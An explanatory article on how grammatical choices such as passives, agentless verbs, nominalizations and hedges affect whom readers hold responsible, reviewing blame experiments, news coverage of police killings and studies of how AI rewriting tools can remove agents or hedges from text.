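# How AI rewriting shifts who appears responsible in a text

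## How does a sentence show who is responsible?

Writers can describe most events in several ways that are all true and that differ in how plainly they identify the person who acted. Linguists have long studied these choices, and experimenters have tested whether they change whom readers hold responsible. The choices matter for artificial intelligence because people now pass much of their writing through systems that correct, polish or shorten it, and a system that rewords a sentence may also change who appears to have done what. Take one event on a hospital ward, told in six ways:

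- "The nurse gave the wrong dose."
- "The wrong dose was given by the nurse."
- "The wrong dose was given."
- "The patient received the wrong dose."
- "A medication error occurred."
- "The nurse may have given the wrong dose."

A hospital could print any of the six sentences in an honest report. But "A medication error occurred" leaves out the nurse, and even "The nurse gave the wrong dose" leaves out the pharmacist who may have mislabelled the vial.

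### Actors, agents and subjects

That pharmacist is an *actor*, meaning a person, group or organisation in the event that somebody might hold responsible for it. The nurse and the hospital are actors too. *Agent* is a narrower term for a role in a sentence. The agent is the participant that the wording presents as performing the action, and the *patient* is the participant that the wording presents as undergoing it. In "The nurse gave the wrong dose", the nurse is the agent and the dose is the patient. To avoid confusion, the person in the bed is called "the hospital patient" from here on.

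People often confuse the agent with the grammatical subject, which in an ordinary English statement is the phrase before the verb. In "The nurse gave the wrong dose", the nurse is both. In "The wrong dose was given by the nurse", the subject is the dose, but the agent is still the nurse. "The patient received the wrong dose" has a person as its subject and an active verb, but the patient is what linguists often call the recipient, and the clause has no agent.

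In the *active voice*, a verb like "give" takes the agent as its subject. In the *passive voice*, the subject is typically the patient, and the agent either moves into a phrase with "by" or is left out. In *Fear and Loathing of the English Passive*, the grammarian Pullum (2014) calls passives with a by-phrase long and those without one short. A short passive such as "The wrong dose was given" is also called an *agentless passive*.

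A long passive still names the actor, in a by-phrase. Pullum notes that it is true in the same circumstances as its active partner, with exceptions for negation, words like "many" and generalisations. For example, "Many nurses did not report the error" can be true even if many others did, while "The error was not reported by many nurses" suggests that few did. The passive also changes the emphasis, but specialists disagree about how. In *Officer-Involved*, a study of how US television news words police killings, the economists Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) treat the by-phrase as a place where readers notice the agent less. Pullum thinks it is ideal for stressing the agent, because the information in a by-phrase must be at least as new as the subject. In a conversation about YouTube, "It was bought by Google" emphasises Google. Both views can be right, because "by the nurse" stands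 out as new information when everyone already knows about the dose but can seem like an afterthought to someone skimming.

### Sentences without an agent

If the writer removes "by the nurse", the reader no longer learns who acted but still learns that someone or something did. Pullum's example is "The president's authority has been much diminished", which cannot be true unless some person or circumstance diminished it.

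An *agentless intransitive* describes an event without naming or implying a doer, as in "The candle toppled". The clause is true whether somebody knocked the candle or a draught blew it over. Moreno-Medina and colleagues give the example of "die". Unlike "kill", it doesn't require a killer, since a man can die with nobody else present, and English doesn't allow "an officer died him". "Occur", "happen" and "ensue" work the same way.

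*Nominalization* turns an action into a noun, which lets a writer leave out the actor without readers noticing a gap. The best-known case in the work of Moreno-Medina and colleagues is "officer-involved shooting", which mentions an officer but doesn't make clear whether the officer fired or whether anyone died. "A medication error occurred" puts a nominalization in an agentless intransitive, so neither the noun nor the verb requires any mention of the nurse. "Error" also classes the event as a mistake, while "The wrong dose was given" leaves open whether it was one.

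Moreno-Medina and colleagues rank the constructions from most to least clear about causation: active, passive with the agent, nominalization, passive without an agent, and intransitive. They take the ranking from linguistic theory and point out that writers often combine the constructions. The ranking suits their material, where the usual noun phrase still contains the word "officer". A noun phrase like "medication error" doesn't mention the nurse, so it probably belongs lower.

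An editor whose only rule is to write nothing untrue can nearly always delete an agent, but needs evidence to add one. If the nurse gave the wrong dose, it follows that the wrong dose was given and (near enough) that a medication error occurred. Each step removes information without adding anything false. The reverse steps are risky, since a doctor might have given the dose.

The familiar advice to avoid the passive is a poor guide to whether a sentence shows who is responsible. Pullum collected published complaints about "passives" that are not passive, including "a struggle ensued", from the arrest affidavit for George Zimmerman, who had shot the unarmed teenager Trayvon Martin. Many of the critics had noticed a missing agent and mistakenly called it a passive. Others seem to have used the term for almost anything they disliked. An editing rule aimed at passives would rewrite "The wrong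 dose was given by the nurse", which identifies the nurse, but would skip "A medication error occurred", which is active and identifies no one.

The last of the six sentences differs from the first only in certainty. "May have" is a *hedge*, a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, like "allegedly" or "I think". The philosophy paper *Hedged testimony* compares "The corgi splooted" with "The corgi splooted, I think", which has the same content but commits the speaker less firmly. Not every word called a hedge weakens commitment. The University of Oxford's teaching page *Textual Example* distinguishes shields, which protect the writer from full commitment, from approximators, which make the content itself less precise, as "somewhat" does in "somewhat less convincing". "The nurse gave a somewhat high dose" is a firm statement about a vague amount.

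In "The nurse may have given the wrong dose," the nurse is still both subject and agent. The hedge is ambiguous because the writer may doubt that it was this nurse or that the dose was wrong. "The wrong dose was given, allegedly by the nurse" confines the doubt to the nurse. Adding a hedge to a true statement is usually safe, but deleting one, unlike deleting an agent, can turn a suspicion into an accusation. Whether a hedge makes readers blame the nurse less is a question for experiments.

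### Cause, blame and liability

A reader may draw three different conclusions about the nurse: that she caused the harm, that she is morally to blame for it, and that she should pay or face punishment. If the pharmacy had put the wrong label on the vial, her injection would still have caused the overdose, but few people would find her morally at fault for trusting the label. The hospital might have to pay for the patient's extra week there, even though it did not give the injection.

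People can also be blamed or penalised without having given a wrong dose. A supervisor who saw the mistake coming and kept quiet may deserve blame even though someone else gave the injection. A licensing board may penalise a nurse for skipping a check even if the dose was right.

*Blame* is a reader's judgment that an actor is morally at fault, as distinct from having caused the event. Liability is the question of who should pay or be punished. Grammar bears directly only on cause, since an agent is the participant that the wording presents as acting. To assign blame, readers also draw on what they know or assume about labels, workloads and intentions. The experiments on accident reports were designed to test how far wording alone can shift readers toward blame. Their results are easier to interpret when researchers ask about each judgment separately. In an online experiment, Moreno-Medina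 and colleagues used one measure for the officer's moral responsibility and another for the penalties that participants wanted.

### Ordinary reasons for leaving the actor out

Writers routinely omit agents for innocent reasons, often because they do not know who acted. When the police kill someone, reporters can generally write that an officer did it. When a civilian is the killer, there may be no suspect yet, and "a 40-year-old man was shot last night" is the natural sentence. Moreno-Medina and colleagues therefore compared the police cases only with civilian killings that had a named suspect.

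Other agents are left out because they are too obvious to mention. One of Pullum's examples concerns a patient whose symptoms were minor when she "was first diagnosed with cancer", and readers can assume that a doctor made the diagnosis. An agent may also be left out because it is off the topic. Pullum points out that Wikipedia's article on John F. Kennedy begins its account of the assassination with Kennedy as the subject of a short passive, which makes sense because the article is about him.

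Sometimes nobody has yet proved who acted. A ward manager who writes up the event before anyone has checked the records can vouch for "The wrong dose was given". Writing "The nurse gave the wrong dose" at that point would mean accusing someone on a guess.

Motives are hard to infer from grammar, as company managers' use of the passive shows. In *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted passives in the question-and-answer part of 105,642 calls in which US firms discussed their results. On average, about 6.5% of sentences contained a passive, and the share rose in recessions. Managers may have been dodging blame, or they may have been describing things that happened to their firms in a recession and that they did not cause, a reading Tao and colleagues allow for. The count can't be used to tell which explanation is right, partly because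 it includes passives that name who acted ("The forecast was revised by the analysts") as well as those that don't ("The forecast was revised").

Leaving out who acted starts to look evasive when the writer knows who it was and could safely say so, and the reader has some reason to want to know. These conditions depend on the situation, so a reader can't tell from the clause alone whether they hold.

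### What AI rewriting covers

AI rewriting here means correcting grammar, polishing, changing the tone and summarising. Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac* describes a single menu for all of these, with buttons for Proofread, Rewrite and Summarize and a choice of Friendly, Professional or Concise. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that, in a study of ChatGPT use up to mid-2025, writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those writing messages asked for changes to existing text. David Deming, a co-author of the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most of this writing was summarising, critiquing, cutting or translating.

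The *source text* is the text before the AI changes it. A *responsibility shift* is a change between the source text and the rewrite in how strongly the wording presents an actor as having caused the event. The usual rewriting instructions neither require such a shift nor rule it out. A user who types "keep its meaning" has not said whether the agent is part of the meaning, and a true statement remains true when its agent is deleted. The system also seldom has information about why the writer chose the original wording. Given only "The wrong dose was given", it cannot determine whether the writer was being cautious or evasive.

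In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave short messages to small open-weight models. When asked to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, the models changed 2% to 6% of the words. The study measured signals such as hostility and politeness, not responsibility, but edits of this size can change who appears responsible. Deleting "by the nurse" from a 100-word note changes 3% of it and removes the mention of who acted. Turning "may have given" into "gave" also changes 3%, and it presents a possible action as certain.

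*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes a student's draft that concludes "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. This is a single example, and the main set-up also gave the model an expert's comments on the draft, which may have led it to change more than grammar. Grammar tools were already making this kind of change before chatbots. An old Microsoft support page shows Word turning a passive sentence about a kingdom and the three magicians who created it into an active one, "for clarity". Word could make this change safely only because the original sentence named the magicians in a by-phrase.

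When asked simply to polish a message and keep its meaning, the models that Chen and Chen tested changed 10% to 36% of the words. One writer had predicted that "some drunk moron will start another one soon". Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, changed this to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". Chen and Chen use the example to show that the rewrite removed the hostility, but it also removed the person who would start the incident. They did not count how often rewrites remove the person responsible.

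Newer and larger models show a related tendency. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories. The density of first-person pronouns fell by about 9%, clauses like "I walked" became rarer, and abstract nouns such as "situation" became more common. In a personal story "I" is often the agent, so a nurse who wrote "I gave the wrong dose" might get back something closer to "a dosing error". This is an inference, because van Nuenen measured style and did not track who was responsible for what.

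A change of tone usually alters more of the text. In Chen and Chen's study, models asked to make a message sound more professional changed 29% to 63% of its words. In many workplaces, "a medication error occurred" is the professional phrasing, so a model that imitates this register may also leave out who made the error. Even a one-word change can affect who seems responsible. Pullum observes that a passive with "got", as in "A man got clobbered", weakly suggests that the man may have brought it on himself. An editor who replaces "got" with "was" to sound more formal removes that suggestion.

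A summary has to leave something out, and English grammar makes some things easier to cut than others. A summariser can cut a by-phrase or a hedge and still have a complete sentence. If it drops the nurse from "The nurse gave the wrong dose", it has to rebuild the sentence because an active clause needs a subject. The shortest replacement is often a noun phrase, such as "Medication error on Ward 3". Moreno-Medina and colleagues note that nominalization helps reporters shorten a story because it refers to an event without narrating it.

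## Does the wording of an accident change whom readers blame?

In English, the wording of an accident can noticeably change whom readers blame. Two psychologists at Stanford University wrote two accounts of a restaurant fire and asked students how much the diner who started it should pay.

### The restaurant fire

In *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010), a diner named Mrs. Smith gets up from the table and her napkin lands on a candle. The fire spreads to the tablecloth and then the carpet. In one version of the story "she toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". The two versions are each about a hundred words long and differ in six verbs. Both mention that Mrs. Smith stood up, reached for the napkin and jumped back, so readers of either version can work out that she started the fire.

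Of the 236 students in the first study, 116 read the version with Mrs. Smith as the agent and 120 read the version with agentless intransitives. On a scale from 1 ("not at all to blame") to 7 ("completely to blame"), the first group rated her 4.83 on average and the second 4.01. The students also decided how much she should pay of the $1,500 that the fire had cost the restaurant and its insurance did not cover. The first group chose $935 on average, 36% more than the second group's $689.

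Each difference is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). Psychologists write this as d = 0.5 and call it a medium effect. In about 65% of random pairs with one reader from each group, the one who had read "she toppled the candle" would blame Mrs. Smith more. If wording made no difference, that figure would be 50%.

Fausey and Boroditsky also tested whether readers made Mrs. Smith pay more only because they blamed her more. They gave the story to another 179 students and added the verdict of an independent panel, which had scored her blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. Students made her pay $426 on average after a score of 1 and $974 after a score of 7. Wording still mattered, since those who read the version with an agent asked for $731 on average and the others asked for $578.

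Fausey and Boroditsky conclude that wording can affect punishment directly, without first changing blame. This conclusion is slightly too strong. The panel's score controlled for what the students knew about other people's opinion, but the students could disagree with it, and nobody asked how much they themselves blamed Mrs. Smith.

These studies compare sentences that name an agent with intransitive sentences that don't, and Fausey and Boroditsky explicitly exclude the passive. The results therefore don't show how readers would react to a passive such as "the candle was toppled".

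### An accident that readers could watch

Readers of the fire story knew only what they had read about the event. For a third study, Fausey and Boroditsky chose an event that nearly everyone had heard of. At the 2004 Super Bowl, a performance by Justin Timberlake and Janet Jackson ended with Jackson's breast exposed on national television. In his apology, Timberlake called it a "wardrobe malfunction", a noun phrase that mentions nobody.

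Fausey and Boroditsky recruited 589 participants online. Each read either that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". Some also watched the last six seconds of the performance, before or after reading. All participants then divided 100% of the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance.

Readers who were told that Timberlake tore the bodice gave him 39% of the blame, compared with 30% among those told that the bodice tore. When the wording left him out, nearly all of the blame he avoided went to chance, which rose from 34% to 43%, while Jackson's share stayed at about 27%.

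The results for fines were less clear. Participants knew that a regulator had tried to fine the broadcaster $550,000 and that a court had dismissed the fine, and more than half of them would not have fined Timberlake. The average fine was still 53% higher when the wording made him the agent ($88,818) than when it did not ($57,989).

Wording had about the same effect whether or not people had watched the video. This is the most surprising result, since viewers can see Timberlake's hand move. But six seconds of video cannot show whether he meant to tear the costume or whether it was badly made, so wording could still influence readers on those points.

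### The same fire in Croatian

Twelve years later, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated both fire studies with the original materials. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They tested American adults in English and students in Croatia with a Croatian translation. Posavec (2023), in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, a master's thesis from Zagreb, gives the effect sizes for the first study:

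| Who read the fire story | Effect on blame (d) | Effect on payment (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford students, in English (Fausey and Boroditsky) | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| American adults, in English (Tonković and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Croatian students, in Croatian (Tonković and colleagues) | 0.18 | none found |

The second study, which included the panel's verdict, also replicated in English but not in Croatian. The English result is therefore solid for this story. In Croatian, wording had about a third of the effect on blame and no detectable effect on money.

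The story itself may be part of the reason. Tonković and colleagues suggest that Croatian students may have little experience of restaurants with candles on the table, or of what such places charge. Croatians may also not expect a guest to pay for an accident, even one that was her fault. Posavec therefore wrote 13 new accidents in Croatian, including a drone that hits a cyclist and a red shirt that gets into the white laundry. He gave them to 462 people aged 18 to 30, who read some versions with an agent and some without.

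Wording affected blame in four of the 13 accidents, and in only one after a strict correction for running so many tests. It did not affect punishment in any of them. In four other accidents, readers blamed the person slightly more in the agentless version. Averaged over all 13, the effect on blame is about d = 0.06. The readers were unpaid volunteers who could probably guess after two or three stories that the study was about blame, which may have made them more careful. But wording also made no difference in the accident that everyone read first, which had six altered verbs, as the restaurant fire did.

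The drone story was the exception. In one version, a man steers the drone towards a cyclist by mistake. In the other, the drone heads for the cyclist and crashes into his bicycle. Readers blamed the operator less in the second version (4.83 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale). Posavec points out that this was the only story in which removing the person left another moving thing, here the drone, to take over his role as the agent.

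The weak Croatian results may reflect how Croatian speakers usually describe accidents. Posavec reviews earlier experiments in which English speakers usually described even accidents with an agent, while speakers of Japanese and Spanish more often left the agent out when nobody meant to do harm. If "the vase broke itself" is the ordinary way to describe a broken vase, as it is in Spanish, readers have no reason to infer anything from the missing agent. Croatian may work the same way, but nobody has measured which form its speakers prefer.

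Translation can shift responsibility even when each sentence is normal in its own language. Fausey and Boroditsky, and also Posavec, recount a California case that the linguist Filipović analysed. A Spanish-speaking suspect told the police "se me cayó", roughly "to me it happened that she fell". The interpreter translated this as "I dropped her", which is natural English, and the officer took it as an admission of guilt. A translation system also has to choose between natural English and wording that keeps the sense of an accident.

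The English figures should not be applied to other languages. They may not hold for other English stories either, because they come mostly from one fire and one torn costume. Until someone tests Posavec's 13 accidents in English, it will be hard to tell whether the effect shrank because of the language or because wording matters less in most accidents than in Mrs. Smith's.

### Judgments also shape wording

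The researchers chose the wording in all of these experiments, whereas writers outside the laboratory choose their own, often after making up their minds about what happened. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, Buyruk and Boroditsky (2023) showed participants an event in which a person caused damage intentionally, caused it accidentally or was only a bystander. The participants described what they had seen, said whether they thought it was intentional and decided how much the person should pay for the damage.

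Participants who thought the person had acted on purpose were more likely to use verbs with an agent, and those who used such verbs were more likely to make the person pay more. People's judgments probably guided their wording. Since participants chose their own words, the wording may also have made their judgments harsher.

A writer's grammar carries some information about what the writer believes. A ward manager who writes "the nurse dropped the vial" is probably a little more inclined to hold the nurse responsible than one who writes "the vial fell". An AI system that swaps one sentence for the other changes that information, even if the swap reflects no judgment about who was responsible.

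### Courtrooms and an internet forum

The effect of wording on blame is hard to isolate in ordinary texts, because what happened also affects how people describe it. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of London's central criminal court, the Old Bailey, from 1674 to 1913. Trials whose records contain "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict 77% of the time, compared with 57% for "it burned". For "killed" and "died" in killing cases, the figures were 65% and 56%. The wording may have swayed juries, but Fausey and Boroditsky note that people may also have been more likely to say "he burned it" when the defendant really had.

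Reddit has a much larger collection of amateur verdicts, in a forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, collected 22,795 of these posts. Readers had found the poster at fault in about 40% of them. Zhou and colleagues then used semantic role labelling, which automatically marks who did what to whom in each clause, to count how often posters presented themselves as agent or patient.

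Authors whom readers blamed made up 50.2% of the agents in their own posts, compared with 48.2% for authors whom readers cleared. Blamed authors were patients slightly less often, at 23.2% against 23.8%. With so many posts, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they help little in predicting a verdict. A program given only the length of a post scored 0.55 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and adding the counts of agents and patients raised the score to 0.56.

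Zhou and colleagues had also expected blamed authors to be the subject of passive sentences more often, because some laboratory work had found that victims seem more responsible when they are the subject of a passive. They found the reverse. The author was the subject of 37.4% of the passives in blamed posts and 45.8% in the others. This is consistent with their finding that blame on the forum was associated with being the agent. In "I was removed from the bridal party", one of their examples, the author is the patient, and somebody else did the removing.

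The forum results show only a correlation, because no two posts describe the same event in different words. Someone who shouted at a waiter has more reason to write "I shouted" than someone the waiter insulted, and readers may be blaming the shouting rather than the wording. Zhou and colleagues also mention that authors may phrase things to look innocent, or that those who feel guilty may reveal it in their writing. Voters can also see one another's comments, which may influence their votes. The results fit the fire experiments, but they would look much the same if wording had no influence on readers.

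### When the agent is a machine

Posavec's drone suggests a device can draw blame away from its user. Companies often describe their AI systems as agents, with sentences like "Gemini can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested whether such wording shifts responsibility from a company to its product.

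Petersen and Almor asked students at the University of South Carolina to read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, a recommendation for the cure "was generated by Dr A.I." They excluded people who did not finish or could not recall the story. The remaining 122 participants rated how responsible the chatbot, the company and the hospital patients were on a 100-point scale.

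The average ratings hardly differed. Readers gave the chatbot 49.9 when it "made an error" and 49.1 in the other version. They gave the company 72.1 and 69.3, rating it slightly *more* responsible when the wording presented the chatbot as acting on its own. Yet Petersen and Almor report a main effect in the opposite direction, with the company rated less responsible in that version (p = 0.036).

The reported effect comes from a statistical model that let the effect of wording vary with people's experience of AI. In such a model, the "main effect" of wording often describes people at the zero point of the experience scale rather than the average person, which may be why it disagrees with the raw averages. By the model's estimates, participants with little experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible when the wording made it the agent, while more experienced participants did not. Experience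 mattered far more than wording. The least experienced quarter rated the chatbot's responsibility at 60 on average, and the most experienced quarter rated it at 34.

Even a clear result would be hard to attribute to grammar. "Was generated by Dr A.I." is passive but still names Dr. A.I. as the agent, as the other version does. The versions also differ in content, since one calls the advice an error and the other describes the chatbot as working from "the company's data". The experiment is therefore weak evidence that describing an AI as an agent protects its maker from blame. The idea is still plausible, and a larger study with better-matched texts could test it.

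### Two explanations

Two things could explain why readers blame Mrs. Smith more after reading "she toppled the candle" than "the candle toppled." When every clause names her as the agent, readers may picture a clumsy woman knocking things over, rather than things going wrong around her. Alternatively, they may infer that the writer thinks she was at fault, since the writer could have written "the candle toppled" but didn't.

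In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of how wording affects thought, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) accept that both explanations, and emotion, can play a part. They argue that the effects of wording are mostly a sensible response to messages that convey different information. This fits the fire story, where readers who blame Mrs. Smith less after reading "the candle toppled" may be responding sensibly, because they know less about what she did.

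The existing experiments give each explanation some trouble. If wording worked only by filling in a mental picture, the Super Bowl video should have weakened it, since viewers had a real picture to go on. It didn't. A reader who has watched the clip can still learn something from how the writer describes it, so the video result suits the second explanation better. Eerland, Sherrill and colleagues (2017), in *The blame game*, also cast doubt on a simple version of the first. Readers tend to picture "Mark was punching John" as an action in progress and "Mark punched John" as a completed one, but in five experiments this difference had no effect on blame. (The order in which the story told the actions did have an effect.)

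The panel study fits poorly with the second explanation. Its readers already had an explicit verdict from people who had reviewed the case, so the writer's hint should have mattered less, yet the wording still changed how much Mrs. Smith had to pay. Some direct evidence also supports the mental picture explanation. Tonković and colleagues asked readers how active a part Mrs. Smith had played in the fire, and the Americans rated her as more active after reading the version with an agent. But they might also have done so because they had inferred the writer's view, so the ratings fit either explanation.

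Listeners may well form their picture of an event partly by inferring what the speaker meant. Gerstenberg (2025) describes a computer model of how people choose between expressions such as "caused", "enabled" and "made no difference". The model calculates how much difference a candidate cause made by simulating what would have happened without it, then selects the expression that suits the context. A listener who knows that speakers choose words in this way can reason back from the word to the event.

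Both explanations fit Flusberg and colleagues' general view, and the inference about the writer probably explains part of the effect. Buyruk and Boroditsky's results suggest that this inference is often correct, since people who think an act was deliberate tend to describe it with an agent. The inference would also help explain the weak Croatian results if leaving out the agent is too common in Croatian to reveal anything about the writer.

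Which explanation is right matters more when software does the rewriting. Suppose a nurse writes "I knocked over the vial" and a model changes it to "The vial fell". If wording affects blame by changing how readers picture the accident, they will blame her less whoever chose the words. If it works by leading readers to infer what the writer thinks, they may attribute an opinion to her, or suspect her of evasion, because of words the model chose. In that case, readers who knew that a model had edited the note might ignore the wording altogether. No participant in these experiments believed that a machine had rephrased the text, so the results don't show whether readers would do this.

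## What happens when news reports leave out the person who acted?

US television reporters obscure who killed someone more often when it was a police officer than when it was a civilian, and people who read such wording are less inclined to hold the officer responsible. Both findings come from Moreno-Medina and colleagues, whose study of news language is by far the largest. Smaller studies of violence against women and of road crashes mostly also find that wording can shift blame, but their results differ on whether it still does so when the report names the person who acted.

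### Police killings on television

Moreno-Medina and colleagues obtained the captions of all US television news from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to a database of police killings and a database of gun deaths. This gave them 192,944 stories about 5,759 police killings and 7,943 civilian homicides. They used software to identify which words referred to the victim and which to the suspect, then applied semantic role labelling to roughly 467,000 sentences about the killings.

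They counted a sentence as obscuring if it contained any of four forms: a passive, an agentless passive, a nominalization or an intransitive verb such as "die". The forms overlap. Every agentless passive is also a passive, and "A man died in an officer-involved shooting" has both an intransitive verb and a nominalization.

Reporters use these forms for all kinds of crime, so a count for police killings would mean little without a comparison. The researchers compared police killings with civilian homicides in which the story names a suspect, because there too the reporter could have said who did it. Requiring a name could have skewed the comparison, since a story that names a suspect may be more likely to contain a sentence like "John Doe shot the man". But the results barely changed when the researchers removed every sentence containing a suspect's name. They also changed little when every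 victim was given equal weight, so a few heavily covered killings can't explain the pattern.

Obscuring forms appeared in 35.6% of sentences about police killings and 28.8% of sentences about civilian homicides. The article's introduction describes these as shares of stories, but its tables count sentences. The gap was larger in the first sentence of a story, where reporters put what they consider most important. Obscuring forms were about 40% more common there for police killings, a difference of 12 percentage points.

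These totals overstate how often reports left out the officer. After adjusting for the station and the victim's age, sex and race, passives were 5.1 points more common in sentences about police killings, but agentless passives were only 1.5 points more common. Most of the extra passives therefore still identified the killer, as in "killed by a police officer." Sentences with no explicit agent were 3.4 points more common overall and 7.1 points more common among first sentences.

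Newspapers showed a similar but less consistent pattern. In a sample from 166 outlets, Moreno-Medina and colleagues found wording that obscured who was responsible in 34% of sentences about killings by police and 30% of those about killings by civilians. Nominalizations, however, were more common for killings by civilians. First sentences showed no clear overall difference, although they omitted an explicit agent more often when police had done the killing.

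### How readers judged the officer

In March 2022, Moreno-Medina and colleagues gave 2,402 US adults a five-sentence news story based on a real incident. In the story, an officer answers a report of domestic violence, meets a 52-year-old man and shoots him, and the man dies in hospital. Only the opening sentence and the sentence about the shooting varied. The opening sentence was active, passive with the officer named in a by-phrase, or one of two sentences containing "officer-involved shooting". Half of the participants also read that the man "was reportedly armed".

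Participants said whether the officer was morally responsible for the death. They rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the officer should face departmental and legal penalties. They also divided a possible $100 donation between a group that works for police reform and one that supports officers' safety and health.

The table gives approximate results, calculated from Moreno-Medina and colleagues' estimates. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of readers who held the officer morally responsible.

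| How the story opened | All readers | No weapon mentioned | Man reportedly armed | Support for legal penalties (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 72% | 80% | 66% | 3.73 |
| "was killed by a police officer" | 70% | 74% | 67% | 3.76 |
| "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 66% | 72% | 61% | 3.42 |
| "died in an officer-involved shooting" | 61% | 65% | 58% | 3.47 |

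The passive version that named the officer made no detectable difference overall. Taken together, the two "officer-involved" versions lowered the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13%. They also lowered support for departmental penalties by 7% and for legal penalties by 8%. Readers of the active version gave about $67 to police reform, and readers of the "officer-involved" versions gave about 4% less.

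Wording seemed to matter less when the story mentioned a weapon. The "officer-involved" versions lowered moral responsibility by 12 points without a weapon and by 7 points with one, and in the armed cases their effects on penalties were no longer statistically significant. Moreno-Medina and colleagues had predicted this because they expected some readers to find the shooting of an armed man justified however a reporter described it. But the difference between the armed and unarmed cases was not itself significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence for their prediction.

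Adding that the man was reportedly armed lowered judgments of moral responsibility by 9 points, as much as the "officer-involved" wording did. It lowered support for legal penalties by 0.83 points on the seven-point scale, nearly three times as much as the wording did. An editor can therefore change readers' judgments more by adding or cutting one such fact than by changing the grammar.

The "died" version had the largest effect on moral responsibility, but it differs from the others in more than its main verb. Later in that version, the man "got wounded", while in the others an officer shot him or he was shot. A wound sounds less serious than a shooting. If Pullum is right that passives with "got" weakly suggest that someone brought something on himself, the phrase may also have shifted some blame to the dead man.

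Moreno-Medina and colleagues also looked for an effect outside the experiment by matching answers from a national election survey to the wording of local coverage from the same day or the day before. When coverage of a police killing was more obscuring, people supported police funding more. Coverage from the week after the survey showed no such association. The association is tiny, though. Going from no obscuring sentences to only obscuring sentences corresponds to an increase of 0.034 points on a five-point scale, about 1% of the average answer. The article's text reports a 9.5% increase for a much smaller change in coverage, which is inconsistent with its own table.

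### Where reporters get the wording

Television reporters most often used wording that obscured who did the killing when an officer had the most to gain from it. They used it more for police killings than for civilian killings, by 13 points when the victim had no reported weapon and by about 6 points when he had one. The gap was also larger when body-camera footage existed and when the victim was not fleeing.

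Moreno-Medina and colleagues found little sign that conservative broadcasters or audiences that like the police explain the gap. It was about the same at stations owned by Sinclair, a conservative broadcasting group, as at other stations, and it was no larger in Republican-leaning areas.

They think police departments are a more likely source. In 2021, Los Angeles officers killed a suspect and a 14-year-old girl, Valentina Orellana-Peralta, who was in a dressing room behind a wall. The department tweeted that an officer-involved shooting "occurred", that one of the officer's rounds "penetrated a wall", and that officers found a victim "who was struck by gunfire". Readers can work out from the tweet who killed her, but it doesn't state this directly.

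To test the idea, Moreno-Medina and colleagues searched the websites of the 25 largest police departments. Six had published written accounts of shootings from the relevant years, and 60 of the killings they described were also covered in 1,366 television stories. When a department's account left out the agent more often, so did the coverage. Their estimate implies that the share of television sentences without an agent would be 22 percentage points higher if a department never named an agent for the killing than if it always did. The link was stronger for local stations (27 points) than for stations elsewhere (18 points). The study compared killings by the same department, so the link does not merely reflect some cities having both police departments and reporters who tend to write vaguely.

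Sixty killings is a small sample, and the facts of a case can shape both the police statement and the news report. If a man dies in hospital two days after the shooting, the police and the reporter will both naturally write that he "died". Departments may also write more cautiously when they expect a lawsuit, which would help explain the difference between armed and unarmed victims. Moreno-Medina and colleagues call the evidence "not definitive". The most plausible explanation is still that reporters copy the police's wording, since on a deadline they often have little other information.

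The participants in the experiment also tended to copy the story's grammar when they retold it in their own words a few minutes after reading it. About 73% of those who had read the active version used the active voice, compared with 38% of those who had read the "died" version.

An AI system that summarises a police statement could easily pass on its grammar in the same way. The summary would contain no responsibility shift, because it would present the officer exactly as the statement did, but its readers would still get the department's wording. Moreno-Medina and colleagues did not study whether models copy these grammatical forms.

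### Violence against women

The suspicion that passives protect perpetrators is much older than the police study and owes a lot to research on reports of rape and domestic violence. *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence* (Henley, Miller and Beazley, 1995) classified 1,501 verbs from news stories as active or passive. According to the figures from that study given in *Writing about rape* (Bohner, 2001), "raped" was passive 70% of the time, "robbed" 56%, and "thanked" and "forgave" 27%.

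But "murdered" had the highest figure, at 76%, so reporters were not singling out rape. Henley and colleagues offered several innocent explanations, including that newspapers often can't name a suspect before a conviction and that a murder victim can't tell a reporter who did it.

In a separate experiment, Henley and colleagues had 54 college students read invented news reports of rape, battery, robbery and murder. When the reports of violence against women were in the passive, men thought the victim had suffered less harm and the perpetrator was less responsible, but women did not. Both sexes were more accepting of violence against women after reading passives. With so few students, an effect that appears in only one sex could easily be due to chance.

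Later results were mixed. Bohner writes that a 1995 study by Lamb and Keon found no difference between active and passive reports. In his own 1998 experiment, voice mattered only to readers who believed myths about rape, such as the idea that women often provoke it. These readers held the attacker less responsible after a passive report if the story contained details that fit the myths, and more responsible if it did not.

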